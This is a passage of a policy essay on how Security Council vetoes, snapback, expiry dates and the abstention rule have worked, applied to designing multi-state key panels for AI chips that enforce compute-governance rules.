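By the late 1990s China, France and Russia wanted to relax the embargo, which had done serious harm to Iraqi civilians, but the United States and Britain wanted to keep up the pressure on Saddam Hussein's government. The embargo lasted until May 2003, after the two countries had overthrown him. Neither had to veto a draft resolution lifting it, because nobody saw any point in forcing a vote. The official count of vetoes therefore leaves out one of the most important uses of blocking power in the Council's history.

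The embargo on Iraq could continue for years without a new vote, but relief for Iraqi civilians could not. From 1996 the Council let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, but each authorization lasted only about six months and lapsed unless the Council voted to renew it.

Caron suggested that the resolution creating a measure could also set a different voting rule for ending it, so that one permanent member could not prolong it alone. The Council mostly chose expiry dates instead, starting in 2000 with an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea. Expiry dates remove the reverse veto, but they let a government under sanctions escape them if a single permanent member vetoes the renewal.

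### How the Iran snapback worked

In 2015 the negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal reversed the default. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Resolution 2231 dealt with this through a procedure diplomats called snapback.

The process began when any participant in the deal told the Council that another had seriously broken its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed a resolution to do so within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. If the resolution failed for any reason, the old sanctions returned automatically at the end of the 30 days.

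The negotiators deliberately created a reverse veto by having the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief for Iran. A Western permanent member could veto the relief and bring the sanctions back, and Russia could not block their return. If the vote had been on restoring sanctions, Russia could have vetoed it. The mechanism was to expire with resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, and any sanctions that had not returned by then would end permanently.

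A government can also misuse a procedure that it can start alone. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 but claimed in August 2020 that it could still trigger snapback, because resolution 2231 listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the Council's president declined to act. The United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but most other governments ignored the announcement.

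Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, so it failed without a veto. A week later China and Russia tried to postpone the deadline by six months and lost by the same margin. According to the Western governments, the sanctions returned on 28 September, less than three weeks before the power to restore them expired.

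### Sanctions without inspectors

Russia and China did not accept that the sanctions had returned. According to The National, they reject the legal and procedural basis of the European move and argue that the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025. The Council has no neutral way to settle such a question, since any decision about it would face the same vetoes.

Sanctions also need people to run them. A committee of the Council's members supervises each set of UN sanctions, and a panel of experts usually investigates violations. By mid-September 2026 the members had still not agreed on that year's committee chairs, so the Iran committee had no chair and could not work. In April the UN Secretariat had proposed eight experts for the Iran panel, and China and Russia rejected all of them.

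On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Russia and China vetoed the draft, while Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026). The Russian ambassador said the draft had no legal basis, which follows from his government's view that no sanctions remained to monitor. The American representative said the panel would have exposed banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. The British ambassador said the sanctions still bound every UN member.

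The negotiators of 2015 had made it possible for the sanctions to return automatically, without the risk of a veto. But the committee and the panel that check whether states obey the sanctions still needed the agreement of Russia and China. The International Atomic Energy Agency continues to report on Iran's nuclear programme, although Iran has made inspections difficult. The agency does not investigate arms deals.

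Snapback still led the EU and Britain to restore their own sanctions, which companies there must obey regardless of Russia's position on resolution 2231. But it did less than its designers had hoped, because governments that deny the UN sanctions exist are unlikely to enforce them.

A chip programmed to return to stricter rules 30 days after a complaint would do so even if two key holders called the complaint illegal, as Russia and China did in 2025 when UN sanctions on Iran were due to return. But a chip that accepts a complaint from any listed key holder would also have accepted the American complaint of 2020, which most Security Council members rejected, because it can check a signature but not whether the United States still belonged to the Iran nuclear deal. Requiring two or three signatures would make misuse harder, but it would also make it easier for a violator's friends to prevent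 a justified complaint. The panel would still need inspectors and factory monitors, and its members could block their appointment.

### When a chip's rules expire

Expiry is central to Aarne and Petrie's plan for rules that AI chips would enforce themselves. Each update to the rules would have a lifetime, tracked by a clock on the device. They use three months as an example and suggest about one month for the earliest versions, when engineers are most likely to find bugs. If an update expires before the owner installs a new one, the device would lock down.

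The purpose is to make everyone follow the latest rules. A milder approach would let owners prove which version their chips run, with the threat of retaliation against anyone who falls behind. Aarne and Petrie see a gap in this. If chips can return to an older version, an owner could install the new rules, prove it, and then go back. If they can't, a state could delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, leaving it the only one still free to do what the new rules forbid.

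Expiry solves this but gives every approver much more power. If each update needs all the approvers' signatures, any one of them can lock down every governed chip by refusing to sign until the current version expires. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's computing while keeping its own.

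They therefore suggest requiring fewer signatures to extend the current rules than to change them. In the simplest version, one approver could extend them alone. But then a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed.

Requiring a majority for an extension makes this kind of cheating harder. It works less well on a very small panel, because with three approvers, two can still refuse together and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's secret key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signs and would not sign two versions for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

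With majority extension, a deadlock leaves the chips running under the old rules. It also brings back Caron's problem. Suppose five approvers must all sign a new version, but any three can extend the current one. Engineers discover a flaw that lets an owner escape the rules, and one state that is already using it refuses to sign the repair. The other four can extend the flawed version, or they can let it expire, which would lock down their own chips and leave the cheater's running. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make an agreement unacceptable to important states.

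The panel could allow a majority to approve repairs while keeping unanimity for new rules. Someone would then have to decide whether an update is a repair or a new rule, since both reach the chip as signed software. The Security Council has had the same dispute over which matters are procedural. An approver who could veto that decision would have a double veto, first over classifying an update as a repair and then over the update itself.

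### A year of renewals

Frequent renewals make a unanimity rule much more fragile. Suppose each of five key holders has a 95% chance of signing any given renewal, independently of the others and of its own past decisions. The chance that all five sign is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the licences or rules need renewing every month, the panel is more likely than not to fail at least once in the first three months, and the chance that all twelve renewals in a year pass is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

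| Renewals in a year | 5-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 3-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (monthly) | 4.6% | 76.0% | 98.6% |
| 4 (every three months) | 35.8% | 91.3% | 99.5% |
| 1 (yearly) | 77.4% | 97.7% | 99.9% |

Each percentage is the chance that every renewal in the year passes. Requiring four signatures instead of five helps almost as much as making each renewal last a year. But longer renewals could leave chips using outdated or faulty rules for longer.

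A real government's decisions would be correlated from month to month. A state that refuses in March because of a trade dispute will probably refuse in April too, and one that has signed eleven times will probably sign a twelfth. If each state decided once, in January, and kept to its decision all year, a 5-of-5 panel would have a 77% chance of getting through all twelve renewals, the same as for a single renewal. If the states decide independently of one another, the realistic figure probably lies somewhere between 5% and 77%. Failures would also last longer, since a state that kept refusing for months would keep the chips locked for that whole time.

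Alliances also affect the odds of renewal. Suppose two of the five always decide together, as Russia and China nearly did on Iran, and the pair still signs 95% of the time. The chance of getting through twelve monthly renewals then rises from 5% to 9% under 5-of-5, because fewer separate decisions can go wrong. Under 4-of-5 it falls from 76% to 50%, because the pair can now block renewal by refusing to sign. Under 3-of-5 it falls from 99% to 92%.

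The 95% signing rate would depend on the voting rule. A state that knows its refusal will stop every chip has more reason to refuse, or to threaten to, than one that expects the others to outvote it. Russia's use of the deadlines on Syrian aid suggests that governments notice this leverage quickly. A 5-of-5 panel might therefore get fewer signatures from each member than a 3-of-5 panel would, making the gap between the two rules larger than the table shows.

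A majority rule for extensions would not guarantee that the old rules survive, either. When the Security Council voted on a plain renewal for Western Sahara, 11 members abstained. Key holders who want new rules might likewise refuse to extend the old ones, hoping that the approaching lock-down will make the others give in.

### A minimum that never expires

To avoid a total lock-down, Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline ruleset, a stricter set of rules that a device returns to when its current rules expire. Under the baseline, a chip would still run any computation its owner chose if it could confirm that it belonged to a small enough cluster with a limited connection to the outside world. Some computations that particular authorities had approved, such as running a model they had judged safe, could also remain permanently available. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights,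 because no later vote could take these uses away.

With a baseline, a failed vote would do much less harm. A hospital could keep using an approved model while the panel argued, and a state would gain less leverage in other negotiations by threatening to withhold its signature. States might also accept a k-of-n rule more easily if they could fall back on the baseline when outvoted on a new version. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a major power, though, because it would still be shut out of frontier research for as long as the dispute lasted.

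The baseline would also be hard to build, and they expect the earliest versions of the technology to lack it. A panel that began with expiring rules would thus face its first disputes with the harshest default. Choosing the size of a "small enough" cluster would be difficult too. Developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount of computing, so a limit that is harmless today might allow something dangerous in ten years. The panel could correct the limit only if it had the power to change it, and owners would then no longer have a guarantee.

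Aarne and Petrie describe a related mechanism that they call a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would install an update only if it gave them new options, so nobody would need to fear that a later panel would use the chips against them. They imagine using it after a serious accident, when governments might agree to ban nearly all large computations and then allow them again one type at a time. However, the panel couldn't withdraw a permission that turned out to be a mistake.

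The panel could use the snapback procedure to loosen rules without that risk. It could allow a new type of training run for one year, after which the chips would return to the stricter rule unless the key holders agreed to continue. A cautious state could accept such an experiment more easily because it could end it alone. Developers would like it much less, since they might build a data centre for work that one government could forbid the following year. Russia could ignore the snapback on Iran with little consequence for itself, but a state whose chips had returned to stricter rules could evade them only by breaking into the chips or building new ones.

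## How veto holders exempt themselves and their allies

Russia has repeatedly voted on draft resolutions about its own war in Ukraine, although the UN Charter has a rule against governments judging their own disputes. Article 27(3) requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on its peaceful settlement. The rule also applies to elected members, but it matters much less for them because they have no veto.

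The rule was a compromise reached at Yalta. At the Dumbarton Oaks talks of 1944, where the great powers drew up plans for the UN, Soviet diplomats wanted permanent members to keep the veto even in their own disputes. The British and Americans thought that parties to a dispute should not vote. Under the compromise, a permanent member would have to abstain when the Council tried to settle that member's dispute peacefully under Chapter VI, but it could still veto sanctions or force under Chapter VII.

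### How the rule fell out of use

Security Council Report lists four conditions for the duty to abstain. The decision must not be procedural, it must fall under Chapter VI or Article 52(3) (on settling local disputes through regional bodies), there must be a dispute, and the member must be a party to it.

Several governments at first obeyed the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain. In February 1946 Syria and Lebanon wanted British and French troops out of their countries. Britain and France denied that this was a dispute, but neither voted, and France said it had meant to set an example. A year later Britain accused Albania over the mines that had killed 44 British sailors in the Corfu Channel, and abstained on its own complaint. The Soviet Union, Albania's ally, was not a party to the dispute, so the rule did not stop it from vetoing the draft.

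The Council's official digest records eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. Counts depend on how a case is defined, since Britain abstained eleven times in 1947 on drafts and amendments about a single dispute, the one with Egypt. Britain and France were the only permanent members to comply in those years.

Other members were already ignoring the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain. In October 1948 the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France all voted on a draft resolution about Berlin, which they jointly occupied, and the Soviet Union vetoed the draft. *Russia's veto in the Security Council* (Milano 2015) identified 16 failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990, according to Security Council Report. The last member to cite the rule as its reason for not voting was Argentina in June 1960, after Israeli agents had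 seized the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on its territory. The United States abstained "in the spirit of" the rule in 1978, over a visit by a member of Southern Rhodesia's government. Britain did not take part in a 1980 vote on Southern Rhodesia, but it did not cite the rule.

Each time a party to a dispute failed to abstain, the next failure became easier to defend. In 1976 the Council debated France's conduct in Mayotte, an island that the newly independent Comoros claimed. The French representative argued that the abstention rule was not binding because many states had ignored it without reproach (Chappell and Svoboda, 2022, *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?*). The argument draws on a real legal principle that the way states apply a treaty can change its meaning if they agree on the change.

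In 2014 Security Council Report thought that members seemed to have tacitly agreed to drop the obligatory abstention rule. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, finds no such agreement and concludes that members must still obey the rule. Kato's argument is more convincing, because governments have kept objecting to breaches, and the silence of the few states that gain from them is poor evidence that the rest consent. Still, nobody applies the rule, so it did not help Ukraine.

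### Three ways around the rule

Governments that want to vote on their own affairs have usually found it easier to argue that the rule doesn't apply to the case at hand than to claim that it has lapsed.

A veto holder can avoid having to abstain as a party to a dispute by calling the matter a "situation" instead. In 1948 a General Assembly committee gave a fairly clear test, under which a dispute exists when a state is accused of breaking its obligations or endangering peace and contests the facts or the conclusions. Most quarrels that reach the Council would pass this test. But the International Court of Justice went by the label in its 1971 Namibia opinion. South Africa had complained that some members should have abstained as parties to a dispute. The Court answered that the Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a situation, and that South Africa had not asked it to do otherwise. According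 to Chappell and Svoboda, some early members had avoided the word "dispute" so that their colleagues could vote.

A member can also deny that it is a party to the dispute. When the Council voted on its observers in Georgia in 2009, Russia had troops in Abkhazia and had recognised it as a state, but had long presented itself as a mediator between the Georgians and the Abkhaz. Council members have debated but not settled whether a government becomes a party by giving one side substantial diplomatic, political and military support. Treating such governments as parties would exclude several permanent members from many votes, but otherwise a government can arm one side and still vote on the dispute.

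The remaining way to avoid abstaining is to move the text to Chapter VII, where the duty to abstain does not apply. During the Falklands crisis of April 1982, Panama asked the Council's president to rule on whether Britain had to abstain on a draft demanding that Argentine forces withdraw. The British representative said the context made it a Chapter VII matter, and the president let Britain vote. The draft got ten votes and needed nine, so it would have passed without Britain's.

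Sponsors therefore have to choose between a tougher draft, which the accused member can lawfully veto, and a softer one, which does less but on which the member should abstain. In February 2022 the sponsors of the draft on Ukraine softened theirs, though for a different reason. According to Security Council Report, Albania and the United States removed the reference to Chapter VII and the finding that Russia had committed acts of aggression, apparently to persuade China to abstain, which it did. The text now looked like a Chapter VI resolution, on which Russia had a duty not to vote, but Russia vetoed it anyway. Norway said Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter, but nobody pressed for a ruling.

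A ruling would have been hard to get. Russia held the Council's presidency that month, so its own ambassador would have ruled first. In 1992, when Libya argued that Britain, France and the United States should not vote on a resolution about the bombing of two airliners, the British ambassador was presiding. He made no formal ruling and later said that the Council had not been dealing with a dispute. The members could vote on whether someone must abstain, but they would first have to decide whether that vote was procedural, and a permanent member could veto that decision (the double veto). Chappell and Svoboda think that every way of settling the question may end in a veto.

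### Voting on one's own conduct

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels against Nicaragua's government and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case because it rejected the Court's jurisdiction. On 31 July it vetoed a draft Security Council resolution about the judgment, and on 28 October it vetoed another. The October draft called for full and immediate compliance, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*.

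The debates show that the words "dispute" and "party" mattered little in practice. Ghana's delegate called the matter "the United States-Nicaragua dispute", the name by which everyone in the chamber knew it, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand seven hundred and fourth meeting* (1986). Honduras, an American ally, blamed Nicaragua's own internal conflict and accused its government of using the Court for propaganda. When the United States objected to the Court's jurisdiction, Spain replied that the Court's statute lets the Court itself decide such questions, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand seven hundred and eighteenth meeting* (1986). The Council has no similar way to settle whether a member may vote.

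Nicaragua's October request also exposed a gap in the Charter. The request relied on Article 94, which lets a state that has won a court case turn to the Council if the loser does not comply. Article 27(3) requires parties to a dispute to abstain only on decisions under Chapter VI and Article 52(3), so on a literal reading a permanent member that loses a case can veto the enforcement of the judgment against it.

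Abstention by the accused state would not always have been enough to prevent a veto. The United States invaded Panama in December 1989 and justified the invasion as self-defence and protection of its citizens. Three days later, it vetoed a draft resolution condemning the invasion, as did Britain and France. Britain supported the invasion, while France regretted the use of force but considered the draft unbalanced. Neither was a party to the dispute, so their two vetoes would have stood even if the United States had abstained.

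American soldiers in Panama searched the home of the Nicaraguan ambassador, and in January 1990 the United States vetoed a draft that criticised the search for violating diplomatic immunity. The American delegate said that the government had already acknowledged the incident and dealt with it, and that the incident posed no threat to peace, according to *Security Council Member Statements Explaining No Votes and Abstentions*. Britain agreed that the matter did not call for Council action, but abstained. Under the 1948 test, the admission might even have preserved the American right to vote, because a government that contests nothing is not in a dispute.

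The table below shows what would have happened to eight vetoed drafts if the members with a direct interest had abstained and all other members had voted as they did. Lawyers could argue about whether the duty to abstain applied in each case.

| Draft | Interested members | For, against, abstaining | Result if they had abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, October 1948 | Soviet Union, United States, Britain, France | 9–2–0 | Fails: six votes, one short of the seven then needed |
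| Korean airliner shot down, September 1983 | Soviet Union | 9–2–4 | Passes |
| Nicaragua judgment, October 1986 | United States | 11–1–3 | Passes |
| Invasion of Panama, December 1989 | United States | 10–4–1 | Fails: British and French vetoes |
| Observers in Georgia, June 2009 | Russia | 10–1–4 | Passes |
| Referendum in Crimea, March 2014 | Russia | 13–1–1 | Passes |
| Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Russia | 11–1–3 | Passes |
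| Referendums in occupied Ukraine, September 2022 | Russia | 10–1–4 | Passes |

Six of the eight drafts would have passed if the rule had been applied, as would the two European amendments on Ukraine that Russia vetoed in February 2025. Russia then voted for the unamended American text, which passed with ten votes, one more than it needed.

Russia has argued that its actions were lawful rather than claiming a right to do as it likes. In 2022 it told the Council that it was acting in self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter and defending the two breakaway republics in eastern Ukraine, though Security Council Report notes that legal experts doubted this. That September its ambassador complained that the sponsors of a draft resolution had written a text Russia could not support so that they could provoke a veto and then denounce it. Russia may well have been right about their motives, but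 that doesn't explain why it had to vote.

### Why nobody objected in 2014

The March 2014 draft resolution on Crimea was about as clear a case for Russian abstention as the Council is likely to get. Parties to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI. Sievers and Daws (2017) point out in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* that the draft fell within that chapter because it urged the parties to seek a "peaceful resolution of this dispute" through direct dialogue. Even so, no member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain.

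Security Council Report suggests that the other four permanent members were wary of drawing attention to a rule that others might use against them. Their records support this. Britain and France had voted on their own invasion of Egypt in 1956, the United States on Nicaragua and Panama, and three of the four on Libya. China had fewer such votes on its record, but it has disputes with several neighbours and would probably not want a precedent for limiting its vote on them. Keeping an unrestricted vote in its own future crises mattered more to each of the four than one resolution on Crimea. Some elected members may not have known the rule well, or may not have wanted to challenge Russia without support.

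### An exemption won by bargaining

Governments can also use a veto on one subject to win protection on another. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, was established on 1 July 2002. The United States had not joined, but the Court could still try Americans for crimes committed in a member country. The American government wanted immunity for its peacekeepers, and the mandate of the UN mission in Bosnia was about to expire.

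On 30 June the United States vetoed the renewal of the Bosnian mission, which 13 members supported. It did not object to the mission itself, in which only a few dozen Americans were serving. The Council briefly extended the mission twice while members negotiated. On 12 July they unanimously adopted resolution 1422, which asked the International Criminal Court not to prosecute peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the Court for 12 months, and they renewed the mission the same day.

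The exemption formally covered every country that had not joined the Court. But it expired after a year unless renewed, which reversed the bargaining position. The United States now needed nine votes and no veto each year to keep it. It got 12 votes in June 2003, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In spring 2004, photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan spoke out against another renewal. The United States could no longer count on nine votes, so it withdrew its draft in June and the exemption lapsed.

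This was only a partial defeat. The United States had also signed agreements in which many individual governments promised not to hand Americans over to the Court, and it obtained similar protection in some later Council resolutions, including the one that referred Darfur to the Court in 2005. A state that can veto something the others badly want can use that power to get an exemption, but if the others have insisted on an end date, it needs their continued consent to keep it.

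### Protecting allies

Permanent members use the veto to protect their allies more often than to protect themselves. Of the 34 drafts that the United States vetoed between 1983 and 1990, 16 concerned Israel, seven would have imposed sanctions on South Africa, and 11 would have condemned the United States itself, mostly over Central America and the Caribbean.

American diplomats have given several reasons for vetoing drafts about Israel. In 2002 the US ambassador, John Negroponte, told other Council members that his government would oppose texts that criticised Israel without condemning Palestinian armed groups. In February 2024 the United States said that a ceasefire resolution on Gaza would endanger talks on releasing hostages, and that April it vetoed Palestinian membership of the UN, arguing that statehood should come from direct negotiations. Some drafts were one-sided, but bad timing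 is a less convincing explanation for vetoes that span fifty years.

Russia mainly argued that Western governments would use any resolution on Syria to overthrow its government, as they had in Libya. This was a serious concern about drafts that threatened sanctions or pressure, but it applied much less to the UN investigation that the Council had set up to establish who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate two days before the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed two more extensions in November, which ended the investigation. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town. That was a reasonable criticism of their methods, but such a flaw is usually a reason to improve an investigation, not end it.

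The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does little to prevent vetoes on behalf of allies unless "party" includes a government that arms or finances one side. *Das Veto in eigener Sache*, an article on vetoes cast in one's own cause, argues that the principle of good faith creates a wider duty to abstain, though it accepts that the consequences of a breach are unclear. The legal scholar Anne Peters describes a more ambitious theory by Devika Hovell, in which the Council holds its powers in trust for all states, so a permanent member violates its duty when it vetoes out of self-interest.

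Defenders of the present practice can answer that the Council is a political body, not a court, so governments can't be expected to set aside their alliances, and elected members also vote for their friends. A broad duty to abstain could also be abused, because a hostile majority could remove a permanent member's veto by accusing it of involvement in any conflict. That risk is a good reason to define "party" narrowly, but it doesn't justify letting a government veto an inquiry into its own army.

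### Interested parties on a key panel

A panel of states holding compute keys would have conflicts of interest in almost every decision, because its most likely members, especially the United States and China, also host the leading AI laboratories. Suppose an American company wants to train a model at a data centre in a Persian Gulf state. The US government wants the company to succeed, the host country wants the income, and China may well want the company to fail.

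The Council's rule is meant to exclude a state that would vote no to protect itself. On a panel that holds start keys, the developer's home state wants to sign, but its signature alone is not enough to start anything. If all five states must sign and the home state always would, excluding it changes nothing, because the other four must still agree.

Excluding the home state does make a difference under a looser rule. Suppose a run needs signatures from three of five states, the home state always signs, and each of the other four signs half the time, independently. The run then needs two more signatures and goes ahead 11 times out of 16. If the home state must stay out and the run still needs three signatures, it goes ahead 5 times out of 16. If the panel also lowers the requirement to two, to allow for the missing member, the figure returns to 11 out of 16 and the exclusion has no effect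 on the odds.

Most of the self-interested refusals would come from rivals. A panel could bar rivals from voting too, so that neither the United States nor China voted on its own training runs or the other's. The three states with less at stake would then decide. But the United States and China would have little reason to join a panel on which they could never vote on the runs they cared about most.

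Recusal, in which an interested state stays out of a decision, works better when the panel would act against one of its own members, for example by inspecting a suspected data centre. Without recusal, that member could block the inspection, much as Russia's vetoes ended the Khan Shaykhun investigation for Syria's benefit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Recusal would be safer on a larger panel, because with only two members it would leave the decision entirely to the other side, and China alone could order inspections of American data centres.

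States would also protect their allies differently. Under the any-one licence that Aarne and Petrie consider, a state could shield an ally simply by signing. The Panama vote suggests that panels requiring several signatures are vulnerable too, because a state that stays out of a decision may still have two allies on the panel to protect its interests.

### Whether a chip could enforce recusal

Ignoring one state's key for a single request would be easy to implement on the chip if each state signs with its own key. Petrie and Aarne's signature-checking routine already skips unlisted signers, and a request could include the name of the state to exclude.

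Excluding a state from a decision is harder if the states hold shares of a single key, because the chip can't detect whether that state helped make the joint signature. With five states, designers could create five extra joint keys, one for each group of four, and program the chip to require the key shared by the four states that aren't excluded.

In either case, a chip that normally requires all five signatures would have to accept four. Otherwise, the excluded state would block the run by withholding its signature, as the rule requires.

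The chip can't determine which states have an interest in a decision. It might be able to check its own location and registered owner, but a Chinese company can rent computing in Malaysia, and an American fund can own half of a French developer. A fixed rule, such as excluding the country where the chips are, would be predictable and easy to evade, while a flexible rule would require people to judge each case. If the states on the panel are the judges, and all of them must agree, an interested state can refuse to declare itself interested. The panel would then have the same problem as the Security Council, although any decisions it did reach would be better enforced.

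An outside body could make that decision instead, perhaps a court that would use its own key to name the states to exclude. The United States' response to the Nicaragua judgment suggests that a great power might reject the court's authority. Even so, the chip would not count an excluded state's signature, whereas Nicaragua had no way to enforce its judgment. Because the court could enforce an exclusion, a major state might never agree to such a court.

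### One state outside the rules

Aarne and Petrie identify the most dangerous conflict of interest. If every approver must sign the rules, a state that has secretly escaped them can refuse to sign the fix. The other states then remain under the rules, and the one that escaped decides how long this lasts.

When Russia vetoed resolutions on Ukraine, the accused government again controlled the remedy, but other states could still arm Ukraine without the Council's permission. States whose chips work only under jointly signed rules would have to break into their own hardware or build new chips before they could respond without permission. Aarne and Petrie think this delay could give a state that broke the rules a long lead and push others to take drastic action to stop it.

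Aarne and Petrie illustrate how much the delay matters with a model of two rival powers, in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 and winning an AI race is worth 1.5. If losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cheating has a higher expected value than keeping the agreement only when the cheater's chance of winning exceeds 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. They acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, and that accounting for this could make cheating somewhat more tempting in some cases.

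If the agreement relies only on verification, chips report what they do but don't block anything. The other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning near 50%, so cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68. If the chips enforce the rules and only one side has escaped those limits, its chance of winning might be 90%. Cheating is then worth about 1.22, and honesty is the better choice only if the risk of catastrophe is above 26%. The 90% chance is a guess, but a one-sided escape clearly makes cheating more attractive. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, although if one did collapse, both sides would have unrestricted chips and could start racing immediately.

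The danger depends on the kind of flaw. If a state has to open each chip and tamper with it by hand, it will escape the controls slowly, and inspectors or spies may notice. A software flaw could let it remove the controls from all the chips in the country within days.

The other states may not know who is cheating, and so may not know whom to exclude from the vote on the repair. A refusal to sign is weak evidence of cheating, because an honest state might also refuse if it feared that the repair contained a backdoor. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a given state has found an escape, that a cheater would refuse 90% of repairs and that an honest state would refuse 10%. After a refusal, the chance that the state is cheating is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%, so it is still about twice as likely to be honest. If the other four could exclude a state on suspicion alone, they could also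 invent a suspicion and then send its chips a harmful "repair".

A panel could instead let the other four states suspend the rules for everyone for a limited time. They could not write new rules for the suspect's chips, so a false accusation would give them little control over the suspect, and a cheater would lose its advantage as soon as they acted. But four states, or perhaps three, could then suspend the whole agreement whenever they found it inconvenient. Every chip would be unlocked, and the race that the agreement was meant to prevent would begin.

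## How states act when the Council is blocked

When a veto blocks the Security Council, governments that wanted it to act can still take the matter to the General Assembly, act with a few allies or act alone. A permanent member therefore gains less from a veto if it expects those governments to go ahead anyway.

### Uniting for Peace

The main route through the Assembly is the Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, which lets the Assembly take up a crisis when the Council is deadlocked. The Soviet Union had returned to the Council that August and could veto further action on Korea. The United States, which at the time could count on a large majority in the Assembly, backed the resolution.

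Uniting for Peace applies only when disagreement among the permanent members has kept the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Most scholars think the threat of a veto is enough, although a few insist on an actual veto, according to *Uniting for Peace* (2024), part of the Assembly for Peace Handbook, a guide to the General Assembly's past practice.

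If the Assembly isn't sitting, a majority of UN members or the Council can request an emergency special session, which can meet within 24 hours. The Council's request counts as procedural, so it needs nine votes from any members (seven when the Council had eleven members), and no permanent member can veto it. The Assembly can then adopt recommendations with the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions don't count, so 80 votes to 40 would be enough even if the other 73 members abstained.

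The General Assembly's recommendations are not binding. Uniting for Peace gave the Assembly a faster procedure but no new powers, as the International Court of Justice noted in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. Speed mattered in 1950 because the Assembly met only from mid-September to mid-December. Article 12 of the Charter also barred it from making recommendations on a dispute the Council was handling.

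The General Assembly now meets throughout the year and regularly discusses matters on the Council's agenda, so it can often do without the Uniting for Peace procedure. Security Council Report notes that the Assembly did not invoke the procedure in December 2016 when, after years of vetoes on Syria, it set up a body to collect evidence of serious crimes there.

The resolution also allows the Assembly to recommend armed force. The Assembly has done so under this procedure only once, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN operation in Korea. Lawyers still disagree about whether the request added anything to what the Council had already approved.

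### Suez and Hungary

On 29 October 1956, three months after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, Israel invaded Egypt with British and French support. The United States and then the Soviet Union proposed resolutions calling on Israel to withdraw, and Britain and France vetoed both. On 31 October the Council called the first emergency special session of the General Assembly by 7 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *1st emergency special session* (2024). Britain and France voted against it but could not veto it. The referral needed seven votes, so it would have failed if one supporter had abstained.

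The Assembly met the next day. It called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of all foreign forces, and by 10 November it had passed seven resolutions. It created the UN Emergency Force, the first armed UN peacekeeping force, to supervise the withdrawal. The Assembly couldn't impose the force on anyone, so the soldiers went in with Egypt's consent. When Egypt withdrew that consent in May 1967, the force left, and the Six-Day War began within weeks.

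Britain and France ceased fire within a week of the Assembly's first resolution. The Assembly for Peace Handbook says they also withdrew that week, but their last troops did not leave until late December. Israel completed its withdrawal in March 1957.

The Assembly made the retreat orderly, but American pressure probably did more to cause it. The pound was in crisis, and the United States refused to help until Britain agreed to leave.

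In the same weeks as the Suez crisis, Soviet forces crushed an uprising in Hungary. The Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution, and the Council called a second emergency session of the General Assembly. The Assembly condemned the intervention, demanded a withdrawal and asked the Secretary-General to investigate. The procedure was the same as for Suez, but no government had comparable leverage over Moscow, and Soviet troops stayed in Hungary until 1991.

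### The Ukraine and Palestine sessions

The Assembly has held eleven emergency special sessions, seven at the Council's request and four at the request of UN members, according to the Assembly for Peace Handbook. The two most recent, on Palestine and Ukraine, are still open.

In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Two days later, the 11 Council members that had supported the draft voted to refer the war to the General Assembly. Russia voted against the referral but could not block it. It was the Council's first referral under Uniting for Peace since 1982. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's aggression and demand a complete withdrawal, but Russia ignored the demand.

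The session did have some practical results. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused. Six months later the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, set one up in The Hague. Claimants can record their losses in the register, but it can't make Russia pay for them.

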